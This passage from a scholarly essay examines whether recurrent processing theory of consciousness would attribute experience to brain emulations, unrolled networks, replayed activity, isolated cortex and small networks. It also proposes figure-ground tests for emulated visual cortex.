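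Experiments can therefore establish whether a system has loops, but they can't establish by the same means whether the loops matter to experience, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Lamme in effect rejects that premise, since he wants evidence about the brain to help decide which states are conscious. Temperature offers a precedent. People first judged warmth by touch, built thermometers that mostly agreed with touch, and then trusted the thermometers where the two disagreed. Researchers might come to trust recurrence in the same way if it explained a wide range of human reports. But even if it explained all of them, someone building an emulation still wouldn't know which of the four readings was right.

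Usher and colleagues recommend combining neural, behavioural and first-person evidence, and testing theories on humans instead of on systems considerably different from us. Under this approach, a hypothetical robot could not refute RPT, but the tests also provide little evidence about unrolled emulations, which differ considerably from humans.

Defenders of integrated information theory accept the consequence that Doerig and colleagues consider unacceptable. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, describes a recurrent system and its feedforward twin, and classifies the twin as unconscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) adds that digital computers could in principle emulate any human function without experiencing anything like what we do, because of their physical organisation. Tsuchiya, a co-author of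 the 2023 reply, had already called for a science "beyond functionalism/behaviorism" in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun, 2020).

Their theory derives the importance of causal structure from features that its proponents take to be evident in every experience. Lamme relies instead on experiments and on arguments about what they show, so a defender of RPT who borrowed this reply would need a different reason to think that physical loops matter.

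Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalized the problem in 2021. They distinguished the data experimenters use to infer an experience, such as reports, from the data a theory uses to predict it, such as wiring. If the wiring can vary freely while the reports stay the same, someone can always construct a system for which prediction and inference disagree. But if prediction and inference can never disagree, no experiment could reveal an error in the theory. In a testable theory, changing the wiring must therefore change the reports sometimes, but not always. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, still lists the unfolding argument as a logical threat to theories based on causal structure.

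### How long the equivalence lasts and what it costs

An unrolled network matches a loop only for as many time steps as it has copies of the loop's units. The example in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* covers at least four time steps and passes each earlier state along a chain of units, one per step. *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) likewise limits the equivalence to computations with a maximum number of steps.

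This limit matters less for loops whose activity fades. With a total loop strength of 0.5 and a 24 ms round trip, the response of the two-area model falls to about 1% within 300 ms after the image disappears, so a network that used only the latest 300 ms of input would hardly differ from the loop. If the loop strength were exactly 1, however, the loop would keep a trace of the image indefinitely, and no fixed window would be long enough. People remember things for decades, so an emulation of a person would need a very long chain. The chain would still be finite, because 80 years is about 2.5 trillion milliseconds.

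*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022) suggests that unrolling a human brain over even hundreds of milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical resources". That description fits a lookup table much better. It seems too pessimistic for step-by-step unrolling, where the number of units grows in proportion to time. With 1 ms steps, unrolling 86 billion neurons over 300 ms would take about 26 trillion units, which is far beyond today's hardware but nowhere near astronomical. Schmidt's model of macaque visual cortex would need about 1.2 billion units for 300 ms and 248 billion for a minute.

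In a 2021 talk, *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, Usher argued that the theorems themselves may cover only static functions from inputs to outputs, and not patterns over time or a network's reaction to structural damage. For an emulation, the two-area example answers the point about time, because the unrolled copies reproduce every rate at every step. As for damage, cutting the feedback connection in the loop removes feedback permanently, while cutting one such connection in the unrolled network removes it for only one millisecond. Imitating the lesion would require cutting the connection in all 300 copies. Whether the two networks react differently to damage therefore depends on what counts as the same damage.

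*Time consciousness* (2021) traces the dispute to an assumption that time comes in separate moments. Unrolling adds layers in space and treats the system as receiving an input at one moment and giving an output at a later one. If a brain changes continuously, a stepwise network can only approximate it. That might protect claims about brains, but it can't distinguish an unrolled emulation from a looping one, because both advance in steps.

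### Networks that change while they run

Aaron Schurger, a co-author of the original unfolding argument, has since identified a limit to it. O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger (2025), in *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, consider recurrent networks whose connection strengths change quickly during operation. They offer proofs that a feedforward network with fixed connections is not equivalent to such a network. The proofs draw on the recurrent network's dependence on its own history, its response to disturbance, and the resources a feedforward substitute would need.

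The result assumes that synapses change fast enough to affect perception as it happens. The researchers say the result limits the unfolding argument if consciousness arises from processes extended in time rather than from a static mapping from inputs to outputs. In June 2026 they added that their proofs show only that the unfolding argument doesn't rule out investigating whether recurrence or plasticity is necessary for consciousness, not that either is. They describe plasticity as an example of the looser connection between internal data and behaviour that a testable theory needs. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) goes further, arguing that continual learning is necessary for consciousness.

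A programmer has a way round the proofs for any fixed stretch of time. She can treat the connection strength as one more variable:

$$w_{fb}[n] = w_{fb}[n-1] + \eta\,r_1[n-1]\,r_2[n-12]$$

Here $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Each copy now passes on the current connection strength as well as the rates, and its units multiply the strength by the incoming rate. No connection runs backwards, and the network still learns as the loop does. The network is still unrolled, but it doesn't contradict the proofs, because they apply to feedforward networks with fixed strengths and simple sums.

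With learning, each copy in an unrolled emulation would have to pass on thousands of times more values, because Schmidt's model has about 5,900 synapses for every neuron. If Lamme is right that experience may involve synaptic change, his theory has a practical defence against unrolled emulations, since nobody is likely to build one, but it has no new defence in principle.

### Replaying recorded activity

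Replaying recorded brain activity separates it from the causes that normally produce it. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment in which experimenters record every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then force each neuron to repeat its recorded spikes, overriding input from its neighbours. She presses the button again, because the neurons that control her hand fire as before. Next, the experimenters block all her synapses, which changes none of the spikes. Finally, they cut out her visual cortex and keep dividing the brain until its neurons are scattered, each still firing its recorded spikes.

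Anyone who thinks that spikes are enough for experience must accept that the scattered neurons see green. Gidon and colleagues judge that Lamme's theory implies the same if the role of feedback is to make certain neurons fire. They suspect that adding a causal requirement to avoid this conclusion would be ad hoc.

For RPT the requirement seems less ad hoc. Lamme's theory concerns neurons that act on one another, and during the replay no neuron affects another's firing, so there is no recurrent processing to produce an experience. A defender of the biological reading could say that the experience ends only when the synapses are blocked, because until then the replayed spikes still release glutamate and may open NMDA channels.

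The same group's follow-up, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), makes the requirement of cause and effect harder to state. The researchers simulated five neurons connected in a ring, each receiving input from the three before it. Green light activated two inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated one input and made only one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green and replayed it with a device that monitors each neuron's voltage and injects current only if the voltage departs from the recording.

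Under red light, the device supplied the missing current during the replay, and all five neurons fired. Under green light, the device had nothing to correct, and the neurons excited one another exactly as they would have without it. But the network could no longer respond differently to another colour, because the device would have prevented it.

Functionalists usually define a computation partly by what the system would do with other inputs. By that definition, the idle device changes the computation, and so perhaps the experience, without affecting any neuron. The researchers regard this as a paradox for computational functionalism. They note that integrated information theory also implies a loss of consciousness, but that this is less of a problem for that theory because it concerns what a system could do, even when the system is inactive.

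RPT can avoid the paradox by requiring active feedback loops. With green light, the neurons drive one another while the device stands by, so experience could continue. It stops under a replay that dictates every voltage, because the neurons no longer drive one another. This fits Lamme's emphasis on processing over mere connections. The solution requires understanding causation in terms of the mechanisms actually operating, since a purely counterfactual account would make the idle device relevant again.

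The same situation could arise in an emulation. To protect against hardware faults, an operator might store the values from one run and check a repeat run against them, correcting any errors. If no errors occurred, the check would change nothing. On an account that requires loops to be operating, the second run would be as good a candidate for experience as the first, but sending the stored values to the emulated muscles would not be.

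### Which loops count

| Reading of RPT | Loop run step by step | Unrolled network | Lookup table | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Not on an ordinary processor | No | No | No |
| Dynamical | Yes, with the right time course | Arguably | No | No |
| Functional | Yes, if it organises scenes | Yes, if it organises scenes | Probably not | No |
| Biological, loose version | Possibly, with receptors and learning | Possibly, if the copies pass these on | No | No |

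On the strict biological reading, every entry would be "no".

An ordinary processor contains physical loops, since some of its memory circuits hold a value by feeding their output back to their input. These loops are there whatever program runs, so if any physical loop were enough, a computer reading out a replay would qualify. The wiring reading therefore makes sense only if the loops have to correspond to those of the cortex, as they could in neuromorphic hardware. Under this reading, it makes no difference whether a program on an ordinary processor is looping or unrolled, because the hardware is the same.

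Whether a software loop counts as a real loop depends on what its parts are required to do. The memory cells that hold $r_2$ affect what the processor writes into the cells for $r_1$ 12 steps later, and those cells affect $r_2$ in turn, so a change to the charge in one cell would travel around the loop. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) treats a recurrent program of this kind, with physical registers that an update mechanism rewrites, as a real mechanism. It argues that unrolling shows only that two systems have the same inputs and outputs, so a theory that requires a persistent recurrent component can exclude the unrolled version.

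The hardware indicator that Chandaria and colleagues list requires simultaneous influence, which excludes software loops. But cortical influence also takes time, so the real difference is that a single processor carries the influence between every pair of modelled neurons. Usher and colleagues also doubt that anyone can define an "algorithmic" level in general, and call it ad hoc to treat neurons as mere implementation. This problem is easier to handle for an emulation than for other software, because an emulation's parts correspond to parts of a brain, and the relevant loops are the ones among those parts.

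The unrolled network is the hardest case for the dynamical reading. In both the looping program and the unrolled copies, $r_1$ at step 100 depends on $r_1$ at step 99 and $r_2$ at step 88. A diagram of which event influences which would be the same for both, and it would contain no loops, because nothing in a brain or a computer influences its own past. The two differ only in whether successive events happen in the same place.

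Living neurons constantly replace their proteins, and what lasts is mostly a pattern passed from one moment to the next, as it is from one copy to the next in the unrolled network. This weakens the objection that recurrence requires a lasting neuron that receives the effects of its own earlier activity, as a V1 neuron does in Lamme's account. In software, the difference can come down to whether the program deletes old values or keeps them, and it would be strange for experience to depend on that. The dynamical reading therefore probably has to accept unrolled emulations, even though Chandaria and colleagues conclude that a purely feedforward network would be unconscious on RPT. Their conclusion is still plausible for an ordinary image classifier, in which no later layer represents the same neurons at a later time.

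A lookup table fails the dynamical reading because it has no modelled neurons to influence one another. It gives the right answer about the textured square without grouping the lines, so it satisfies the functional reading only if the function consists solely of producing that answer. Whoever compiled the table may have had to run the emulation to fill in the entries, in which case any experience would belong to those runs.

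Emulators can avoid most of this dispute by keeping one copy of each neuron and overwriting its state. This takes far less memory than unrolling the network, and the resulting program is at least as strong a candidate for consciousness under every reading of RPT.

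## Emulating sensory cortex alone

A researcher short of computing power could leave out most of the brain. She might model one person's V1, V2, V4, V5 and lateral occipital cortex, with every loop between them, in as much detail as her reading of RPT requires. A simulated retina and thalamus supply the visual input. The model has no frontal cortex, no hippocampus to form memories, and no way to speak or move. When she shows it a tangerine on a tablecloth, the feedforward sweep travels up, feedback returns, and the V1 neurons responding to the fruit fire more than those responding to the cloth.

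The patch processes orange recurrently, so according to Lamme's theory it experiences orange if the background conditions hold. This argument doesn't require a frontal cortex. It doesn't require speech either, because Lamme holds that people have experiences they don't report.

The patch's experience would depend on which areas the emulator included. On Kozuch's first formulation, V1 and V4 would be enough for colour, and motion would need V5 as well. His later amendment gives her a reason to keep V2, since magnetic pulses that suppress it 44 to 104 ms after an image appears prevent people from seeing the image. Damage to V3 doesn't seem to impair visual experience, so she could perhaps leave it out.

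The weak point is the claim that recurrent processing in sensory cortex is sufficient for experience, because the evidence for it comes from whole brains. When someone processes a figure recurrently without attending to it, her frontal cortex is still present and could use the result. Kozuch mentions a version of workspace theory on which loops in the visual areas supply the content of experience and the frontoparietal network only routes it. That version fits many of the same recordings, but it implies that an emulation of sensory cortex alone would have the content without experiencing anything.

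Kozuch's actionability condition may exclude the patch too, because only other visual areas could use its representations. A blog post, *Recurrent processing theory and the function of consciousness* (2020), objects more generally that it is artificial to consider sensory regions apart from their role in the whole system, and argues that consciousness needs the whole cortex if it serves learning or planning. Lamme can reply that this describes what experience is useful for, and that experience can exist where it has no use.

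### Emulating arousal or only its effect

Kozuch thinks the background conditions probably include certain activity in the brainstem. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, point out that calling such activity an "enabling factor" is ambiguous. It might enable experience the way lightning enables a forest fire, in which case something else could do the same job, just as a burning cigarette could start the fire. Or it might be part of the physical basis of experience, in which case it would not determine what someone experiences, but without it she would experience nothing.

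If arousal is only a cause, the emulator can leave out the brainstem and imitate its effect. In waking cortex, acetylcholine and other neuromodulators keep neurons close enough to threshold to respond to one another. In deep sleep, neurons fall silent together about once a second. In 2005, Sean Hill and Giulio Tononi built a model of the visual cortex and thalamus, without a brainstem, that switched between waking and sleep-like activity when they changed the parameters of its ion channels.

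If arousal is a component, the emulation has to include the brainstem as well. Bayne and colleagues also suggest a mixed answer. The brainstem and the midline thalamic nuclei, which adjust how excitable cortical neurons are, might be replaceable causes. Higher-order thalamic nuclei, which connect distant cortical areas, might be components.

RPT fits the causal view better. Lamme locates experience in loops that carry information about a stimulus, and on either view the brainstem's contribution carries none. Suppose two emulated patches have exactly the same cortical activity, but one has a modelled brainstem and the other has fixed settings. A defender of RPT who claimed that only the first has experiences would have to add something to the theory that has nothing to do with recurrence. The thalamus is harder to leave out, since signals that pass between two visual areas through it are arguably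 part of the loop.

### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues define an island of awareness as a conscious stream that no sensory input shapes and no movement can express. The emulated patch is not quite an island while the emulator shows it photographs, but it becomes one when she stops and lets it run on its own activity. According to RPT, it might still have experiences then, as long as its spontaneous recurrent activity represented something. People who lose their sight can still dream visually and have vivid hallucinations.

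Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, can paralyse people completely and block many of their senses, so that they appear brain-dead. Some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while paralysed, so experience can continue with hardly any input or output. But these patients had whole brains, including the memory systems that let them describe the episode afterwards.

Surgically disconnected hemispheres are a closer comparison. In a hemispherotomy, which is sometimes used to treat severe epilepsy in children, surgeons cut a damaged hemisphere off from the brainstem, the thalamus and the other hemisphere, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The child remains conscious through the other hemisphere. Much of the visual cortex in the disconnected hemisphere keeps its feedback connections, though a common form of the operation removes the temporal lobe, including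 much of IT.

When Bayne and colleagues wrote in 2020, little was known about activity in a surgically disconnected hemisphere. One brain-scanning study had found unexplained activity in a child's disconnected left hemisphere while the child performed a task. In 2025 Michele Colombo, Massimini and others published EEG recordings of ten awake children before and after the surgery. After surgery, the connected hemisphere looked awake, but the isolated one produced slow waves below 2 Hz, and its overall balance of fast and slow activity matched deep sleep. This pattern persisted for years.

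This is good evidence that feedback connections do not maintain a waking state by themselves. It is weaker evidence about feedback loops without arousal, because the loops may hardly have been running. In 2005, Massimini's group found that a magnetic pulse triggers activity in distant areas when people are awake, but only near the stimulated spot when they are in deep sleep. If the isolated hemisphere responds as it would in deep sleep, its areas are connected but barely exchange signals, and RPT predicts no experience there even without an appeal to background conditions. The recordings also do not show whether arousal is a cause or a component, because the surgery removes the brainstem and its effects together.

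Smaller pieces of cortex do even less. Igor Timofeev and colleagues cut slabs of cat cortex off from the tissue below them. Slabs of 10 by 6 mm produced a burst only about every 10 to 30 seconds. Slabs of 30 by 20 mm have room for more recurrent excitation, which made them more active, but their slow rhythm of about one wave per second still resembled dreamless sleep.

An emulator who ran a patch of scanned cortex with no substitute for arousal should expect the same, but she could easily supply one. Bayne and colleagues speculate that electrical or chemical stimulation might restore an isolated hemisphere's excitability, and perhaps some form of consciousness. Nobody has tried this in a child's brain, and the risk of seizures is an obvious reason not to. In an emulation, the equivalent means changing a few settings. If RPT is right and arousal is only a cause, an emulated patch with this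 substitute is a better candidate for experience than the real hemisphere.

### Brains outside the body and organoids

A whole brain kept alive outside the body retains its brainstem, so it could satisfy even the stricter view of arousal. Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and pumped a solution of nutrients and oxygen through them. Circulation in small vessels and many cellular functions recovered for several hours, and synapses were spontaneously active. The brains produced no EEG signal, but the solution contained a substance that inhibits neural activity, so the experiment does not show what the brains would have done without it.

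Earlier experimenters had kept guinea pig brains alive in the cold without such a substance. Signals still crossed several synapses in a row, and synapses could still strengthen. If recurrence needed only the synaptic change that Lamme suggests, those cold brains would be candidates for experience, and the main reason to doubt it would be that they lacked a normal waking state.

Brain organoids, small structures grown from stem cells, produce spikes, and some produce waves that partly resemble the EEG of premature babies. Slides published by the US National Academies list neurons of both the deep and the superficial cortical layers among the cells that organoids contain. But the presence of these neurons does not mean they are arranged in areas that send feedback to one another.

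Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, apply several theories to human neurons that learned to play the video game Pong on a chip. They conclude that RPT gives no grounds for attributing experience to this culture, because the culture lacks cortical layers and complex areas and so has very limited recurrence. They also think the theory applies only to the human cortex, with some concessions to monkeys, but Lamme allows that the basic mechanisms might extend to insects. Limited recurrence is the better reason for their conclusion, and it would not apply to an emulated patch of adult cortex.

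Since an island cannot report anything, Bayne and colleagues propose measuring the complexity of its activity. One method stimulates the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measures the complexity of the resulting EEG response. It is good at distinguishing conscious people, including those who are dreaming or under ketamine, from unconscious people. An emulator could run an equivalent test on her patch in seconds. But researchers calibrated the method on whole human brains, and it would not show what the patch was experiencing. A published reply, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), questions whether such a measure captures subjective experience at all.

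### How few neurons would do

If five visual areas are enough, perhaps two would be, or a few neurons in each. In 2007 Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner raised this objection to most theories of consciousness and called it the small network argument. Two neurons that excite each other are a recurrent system, so if recurrence is sufficient, two neurons are conscious. A network of seven neurons can also learn and hold something in working memory. Three input neurons connect to three others that compete with one another, and the seventh controls how closely an input must match what the network has stored.

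Herzog, Doerig and Schurger later proposed a checklist for theories of consciousness, and one item is whether a theory attributes experience to tiny networks. This is especially awkward for anyone who wants RPT to cover emulations, because the two equations that illustrated conduction delays describe a loop with feedback, a feedforward phase and a late rise in activity. Requiring arousal doesn't exclude this loop if the emulated patch needs only the effect of arousal, since a suitable constant in the equations gives the two units the same effect. The argument for including the patch without a brainstem therefore also applies to the two-line program.

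The functional reading asks for more than a loop, but it doesn't require many units either. Take a row of five patches, each containing a line that slants left or right. Ten lower units each respond to one slant in one patch, firing at 10 when their line is present. Two higher units each add up the rates of the five lower units that share a slant, and send back inhibition equal to a quarter of the sum. If $n$ patches have the same slant, each of their units settles at a rate $r$ given by

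$$r = 10 - \frac{n\,r}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{10}{1 + n/4}$$

Suppose four lines slant left and one slants right. All five active units start at 10. The four then fall to 5 and the odd one only to 8, so the unit on the odd line ends up firing more because of what surrounds it. Twelve units can therefore produce a late, context-dependent response through feedback. A defender of RPT can fairly object that finding an odd line is not the same as grouping lines into a surface, and that similar contextual effects survive anaesthesia. But a few hundred units with positions in a two-dimensional image could fill in a small square. The function itself does not require a network as large as a visual cortex.

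Lamme accepts much of this. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* he notes that two reciprocally connected neurons already show the difference between feedforward and recurrent processing, and that a third is enough to distinguish local from global recurrence. He adds that modelling binding, attention and working memory takes only a few mechanisms, or "lines of Matlab code". He thinks workspace theory and integrated information theory have the same problem. Taken literally, they imply that all animals and possibly plants have some form of consciousness. He calls this a high degree of panpsychism, the doctrine that all beings, or even lifeless objects, have experiences. One can accept it, or conclude that the theories lack an ingredient that would set a lower limit on which beings and devices are conscious.

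Several features that Lamme has proposed in various papers could serve as that ingredient, but none of them sets a limit by itself:

- Recurrence might have to extend over enough space and time. Two units can exchange signals for as long as their input lasts, and physical distance means little in a computer.
- NMDA receptors might be essential. Two living neurons in a dish can have them, and a program with two units can include their current.
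- Synapses might have to change. The seven-neuron network already learns.

Requiring all of these together with perceptual organisation would exclude the simplest networks. *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this only moves the problem. The more conditions a theory combines, the more arbitrary the combination looks, and a minimum size based on the smallest network known to do the job will keep falling as people find smaller ones. A commenter compares the issue to a table, which is made of planks that are not themselves tables. The commenter is unsure whether that is a difference in kind or in degree, but thinks many people would say kind, while the essayist thinks it is one of degree.

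The same author later conceded that some of these theories may describe only what accompanies consciousness in human brains. If that is true of RPT, the two-neuron network would not be a counterexample to it, but the theory would also have no implications for an emulated patch of cortex or any other emulation. A defender who wants RPT to apply to emulations therefore has to specify which systems fall outside its scope.

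### Whether such a patch would matter morally

Luke Muehlhauser, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy on which beings merit moral concern, focuses on phenomenal consciousness as one commonly endorsed criterion. If any experience is enough, a patch that sees orange merits moral concern. Philosophers who follow Peter Singer hold that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. On their view, a patch that sees orange but feels nothing about it has no interests that anyone could harm.

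David Chalmers disputes the higher bar with a thought experiment about Vulcans, conscious beings who never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be wrong to kill one for a trivial gain. The example is persuasive partly because Vulcans think and have goals that killing them would defeat. The emulated patch has no goals, so someone could agree with Chalmers about Vulcans and still see nothing wrong with switching the patch off.

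The answer changes if the emulator chooses a different part of sensory cortex. According to Bayne and colleagues, electrical stimulation of the cortex can give people sensations of touch and of the inside of the body without using the usual sensory pathways. If loops in the visual areas suffice for seeing orange, then by the same reasoning loops in the areas that process pain might suffice for pain, or for something like it. Lamme built his theory on vision, so this is an extrapolation. According to the Forum essay, there is no plausible account, in terms of basic physical processes, of what separates suffering from other conscious states. The emulator therefore could not rule out suffering by inspecting her model of these areas.

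Bayne and colleagues ask what respecting the interests of conscious organoids would involve, and whether animal welfare law should cover them. The same questions apply to emulated cortex. The National Academies slides warn against attributing consciousness because of superficial similarities or denying it because of superficial differences. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains, and an emulated visual cortex is much more like a brain than a chatbot is.

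Some precautions are easy. An emulator who is studying vision has no reason to include the areas that process pain. She can also lower the patch's arousal, much as the solution in the pig experiment suppressed activity in the brains. With the settings for deep sleep, the patch should be no better a candidate for experience than the children's isolated hemispheres. Figure-ground modulation disappears under anaesthesia, so she can't use these settings while studying it, but she can return to them between experiments.

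## Testing an emulation with figure-ground stimuli

Researchers can show an emulation of visual cortex the same textured squares that Lamme showed his monkeys. They can also read every neuron's firing, remove and restore one set of connections, and repeat a trial exactly, none of which Lamme could do. They could then test whether the emulation has the late activity that RPT associates with seeing, and whether feedback causes it.

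### Pictures and time windows

The emulator should first find each V1 neuron's receptive field by flashing small patches on the simulated screen, as physiologists do, and not rely on the positions written into the model. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* describes a computer model of mouse cortex whose assigned positions tended to lie closer to the centre of the screen than positions measured in the classical way. An error of two degrees would shift a neuron's estimated receptive field from the centre of a four-degree-wide square to its border.

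The emulator then tests each neuron with Lamme's two arrangements, with the square on its receptive field or elsewhere, and with a third picture in which a single texture fills the screen. The lines inside the receptive field are the same in all three. The third picture shows whether the square raises the neuron's firing rate or the background lowers it. *The principles of adaptation in organisms and machines II* (2020) describes a uniform texture of this kind as one of Lamme's own comparisons. The emulator also repeats every test with the two slants exchanged.

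She needs two time windows, both in model time, one before the late activity starts and one after. Windows of 40 to 80 ms and 100 to 200 ms would exclude most of the effect of attention, which began at about 200 ms in the monkey recordings summarised in *Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation* (Papale, Williford and colleagues, 2025).

### A worked example

The firing rates in this example are invented. A V1 neuron fires 30 spikes per second in the early window, whether or not the square covers its receptive field. In the late window, it fires 20 spikes per second when the square covers its receptive field and 14 when it doesn't, so the modulation is 6 spikes per second, or 43% of the background rate.

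In a 100 ms window, those late rates amount to 2.0 and 1.4 spikes per trial, so a single trial gives very little information. If spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, their variance equals their mean. With 100 trials per picture, the standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{(2.0+1.4)/100} = 0.18$ spikes, or 1.8 spikes per second. The modulation, 6 spikes per second, is more than three times as large.

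Showing that the early rates are equal takes more data. The standard error there is 3.9 spikes per second, so an early difference of 3 could easily go undetected in data from one neuron. Averaging over 100 neurons with independent fluctuations reduces the error to 0.4.

The table shows results that would match the animal data. It also shows what RPT implies about visual experience, provided each treatment works as it does in a brain.

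| Condition | Early rates, square / background | Late rates, square / background | Does the emulation see the square, according to RPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake settings | 30 / 30 | 20 / 14 | Yes |
| No feedback from higher areas | 30 / 30 | 14 / 14 | No, or only its border |
| Mask after 40 ms | 30 / 30 | 28 / 28 | No |
| Anaesthetic settings | 24 / 24 | 9 / 9 | No |
| NMDA current blocked | 28 / 28 | 15 / 13 | Less likely, on the biological reading |

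### Removing feedback, masking and drugs

To cut the feedback, the experimenter sets the strength of the connections from the areas above V2 to zero. Lesions to those areas spared the extra firing at the square's border, so she needs to record from neurons that respond to the border as well as those that respond to the middle.

Setting the feedback connections to zero also removes input that V1 neurons normally receive, which might change their firing for reasons unrelated to the square. A better test replaces the feedback with feedback recorded in response to the uniform texture. V1 then receives roughly its usual input, but the feedback carries no information about a square.

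The late firing rates cannot replace this step. *The Time Course of Segmentation and Cue-Selectivity in the Human Visual Cortex* found late signals in human V1 but calls them only suggestive of feedback, because nobody had shown that activity in one area depended on activity in the other.

If the modulation remains after feedback is cut, the emulation separates the square from the background in some other way. The spiking model in *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode* does this through inhibition between layers. Every neuron in its second layer receives inhibition from the whole first layer, so a large background suppresses itself more than a small square does. With the feedforward connections weakened to 80% of their strength, the difference between the responses to the square and the background disappeared without feedback but was strong with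 it. The emulation should therefore also be tested without feedback on faint textures, where feedback may matter most.

Masking requires a second texture that replaces the first after 40 ms of model time. The mask produces its own response in V1, which raises the late rates in the table. But the mask is identical in every picture, so any difference between square and background still comes from the first texture. RPT predicts that this difference disappears, and that it returns when the mask comes later.

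Simulating anaesthesia is the easiest step to get wrong, because the researcher chooses the settings. If she adjusts them until the figure-ground modulation disappears, she has assumed the result. She should first match the model to the spontaneous activity of anaesthetised animals, then fix the settings and present the textures. If the model is right, the modulation will disappear while the neurons keep their orientation tuning.

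To test NMDA blockade, a modeller can reduce the emulated NMDA current and compare the result with the monkey data on APV and ifenprodil. Memantine would be a poor guide, since it strengthened the supposed marker of feedback in people. RPT makes a firm prediction about blockade only on the biological reading. If the modeller has coded the gain of feedback as a rule, removing the NMDA current will not affect figure-ground modulation, which is acceptable on the other readings.

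If an emulation can respond, it can also be tested with a plain bright patch while its late V1 activity is blocked. According to Papale and colleagues, mice could still detect simple stimuli when experimenters silenced only their late V1 activity. If the emulation misses the patch, the blocking has damaged more than figure-ground perception.

### Models that reproduce the late activity

The network that Papale and colleagues built comes closest to the full monkey result. They trained a feedforward pathway to recognise digits, squares and rectangles on textured backgrounds, then fixed its connections and trained a feedback pathway to mark the pixels of whichever shape the network was attending to. Feedback changes a unit's response according to

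$$b = \max\big(0,\; a\,(z + \beta)\big)$$

where $a$ is the activity of the matching feedforward unit, $z$ is the feedback and $\beta$ is a learned constant. With $\beta = 1$ and $a = 10$, feedback of 0.4 raises the response from 10 to 14. If $a$ is zero, no amount of feedback makes the unit respond. The next area down receives the difference $b - a$, here 4, which carries mostly information about the figure.

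The network's version of V1 showed an initial peak, then a difference between figure and background, and then an effect of attention, in the same order as in monkeys. The fit is coarse, since one step of the model corresponds to about 66 ms. The effect of attention was too strong, and the middle of the figure was more active than its edge. The researchers attribute this to training, which pushed every pixel of the attended figure towards the same high value. Early in its response, the network was also more active for the figure than for the background, so it would not meet the requirement of equal early rates.

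The model also has less recurrence than its behaviour suggests. The signal travels up once and down once. Feedback acts on an area that the feedforward sweep has already reached, but it never reaches the units that carry signals upwards, so no activity goes round a loop. A network like this can therefore produce late modulation without the sustained exchange that Lamme describes.

Other models partly succeed using feedback. In *Hierarchical representation of shapes in visual cortex*, feedback from V2 changes the V1 responses over a few iterations until the outline of a figure emerges from noise. Roelfsema's spiking network and the model by Layton and colleagues rely on feedback to mark the inside of a figure.

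Biswas and Coen-Cagli (2026), in *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics*, built a model that repeatedly estimates which parts of a photograph belong together and what features each part has, using each estimate to improve the other. A model neuron's firing rate is the average value of its estimated feature. Without being fitted to neural data, the model produced an initial burst of firing, a decline, a fall in variability between trials, and extra firing near borders. The comparison with neural data is mostly qualitative. They ignored the first four iterations, in which the random starting guess exaggerated the burst, and they used photographs instead of textured squares.

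The decline and the falling variability would be misleading in a test of an emulation. The recordings that Biswas and Coen-Cagli use for both came from anaesthetised macaques, so an emulation could reproduce them in a state without experience. The difference between square and background is a better measure because anaesthesia abolishes it.

### Models fitted to recordings

A model can also learn the right responses directly from data. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on about 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, recorded from some 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, they could adapt the network to predict that mouse's responses to new videos with a median correlation above 0.65, where 1 is the highest value that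 noise in the recordings allows. The network also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, which were not in its training data.

The test stimuli did not include a textured square, but mouse V1 has figure-ground modulation, and a network trained on enough suitable recordings could learn to output 20 spikes per second for the square and 14 for the background. A shared core processes the video, partly with recurrent units, and each neuron's prediction is a weighted sum of the core's features at one location. Unlike neurons in the cortex, the predicted neurons do not affect one another, so switching off all those from the higher area LM would leave the V1 predictions unchanged.

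Such a model can be tested with the pictures, including the mask, but not with the interventions, because it has no feedback connections from LM to V1 to cut and no NMDA current to block. The interventions are therefore the most informative part of the test.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined the network's internal units and called it only a "partial digital twin". Its recurrent stage scored an average of 0.53 on several measures of similarity to V1, while its feedforward stages scored at most 0.32. The stage after the recurrent one achieved its accuracy with many specialised feature maps that look unlike cortex. Too many of the output neurons responded only briefly, which is a particular concern for a test that depends on late activity. They conclude that predictive accuracy doesn't require biological fidelity, but that drawing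 conclusions from interventions requires enough internal similarity.

A purely feedforward network, which has no loops, can still learn effects of context. In *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024), one fitted to neurons showed surround suppression, in which a neuron responds less when a pattern extends beyond its receptive field.

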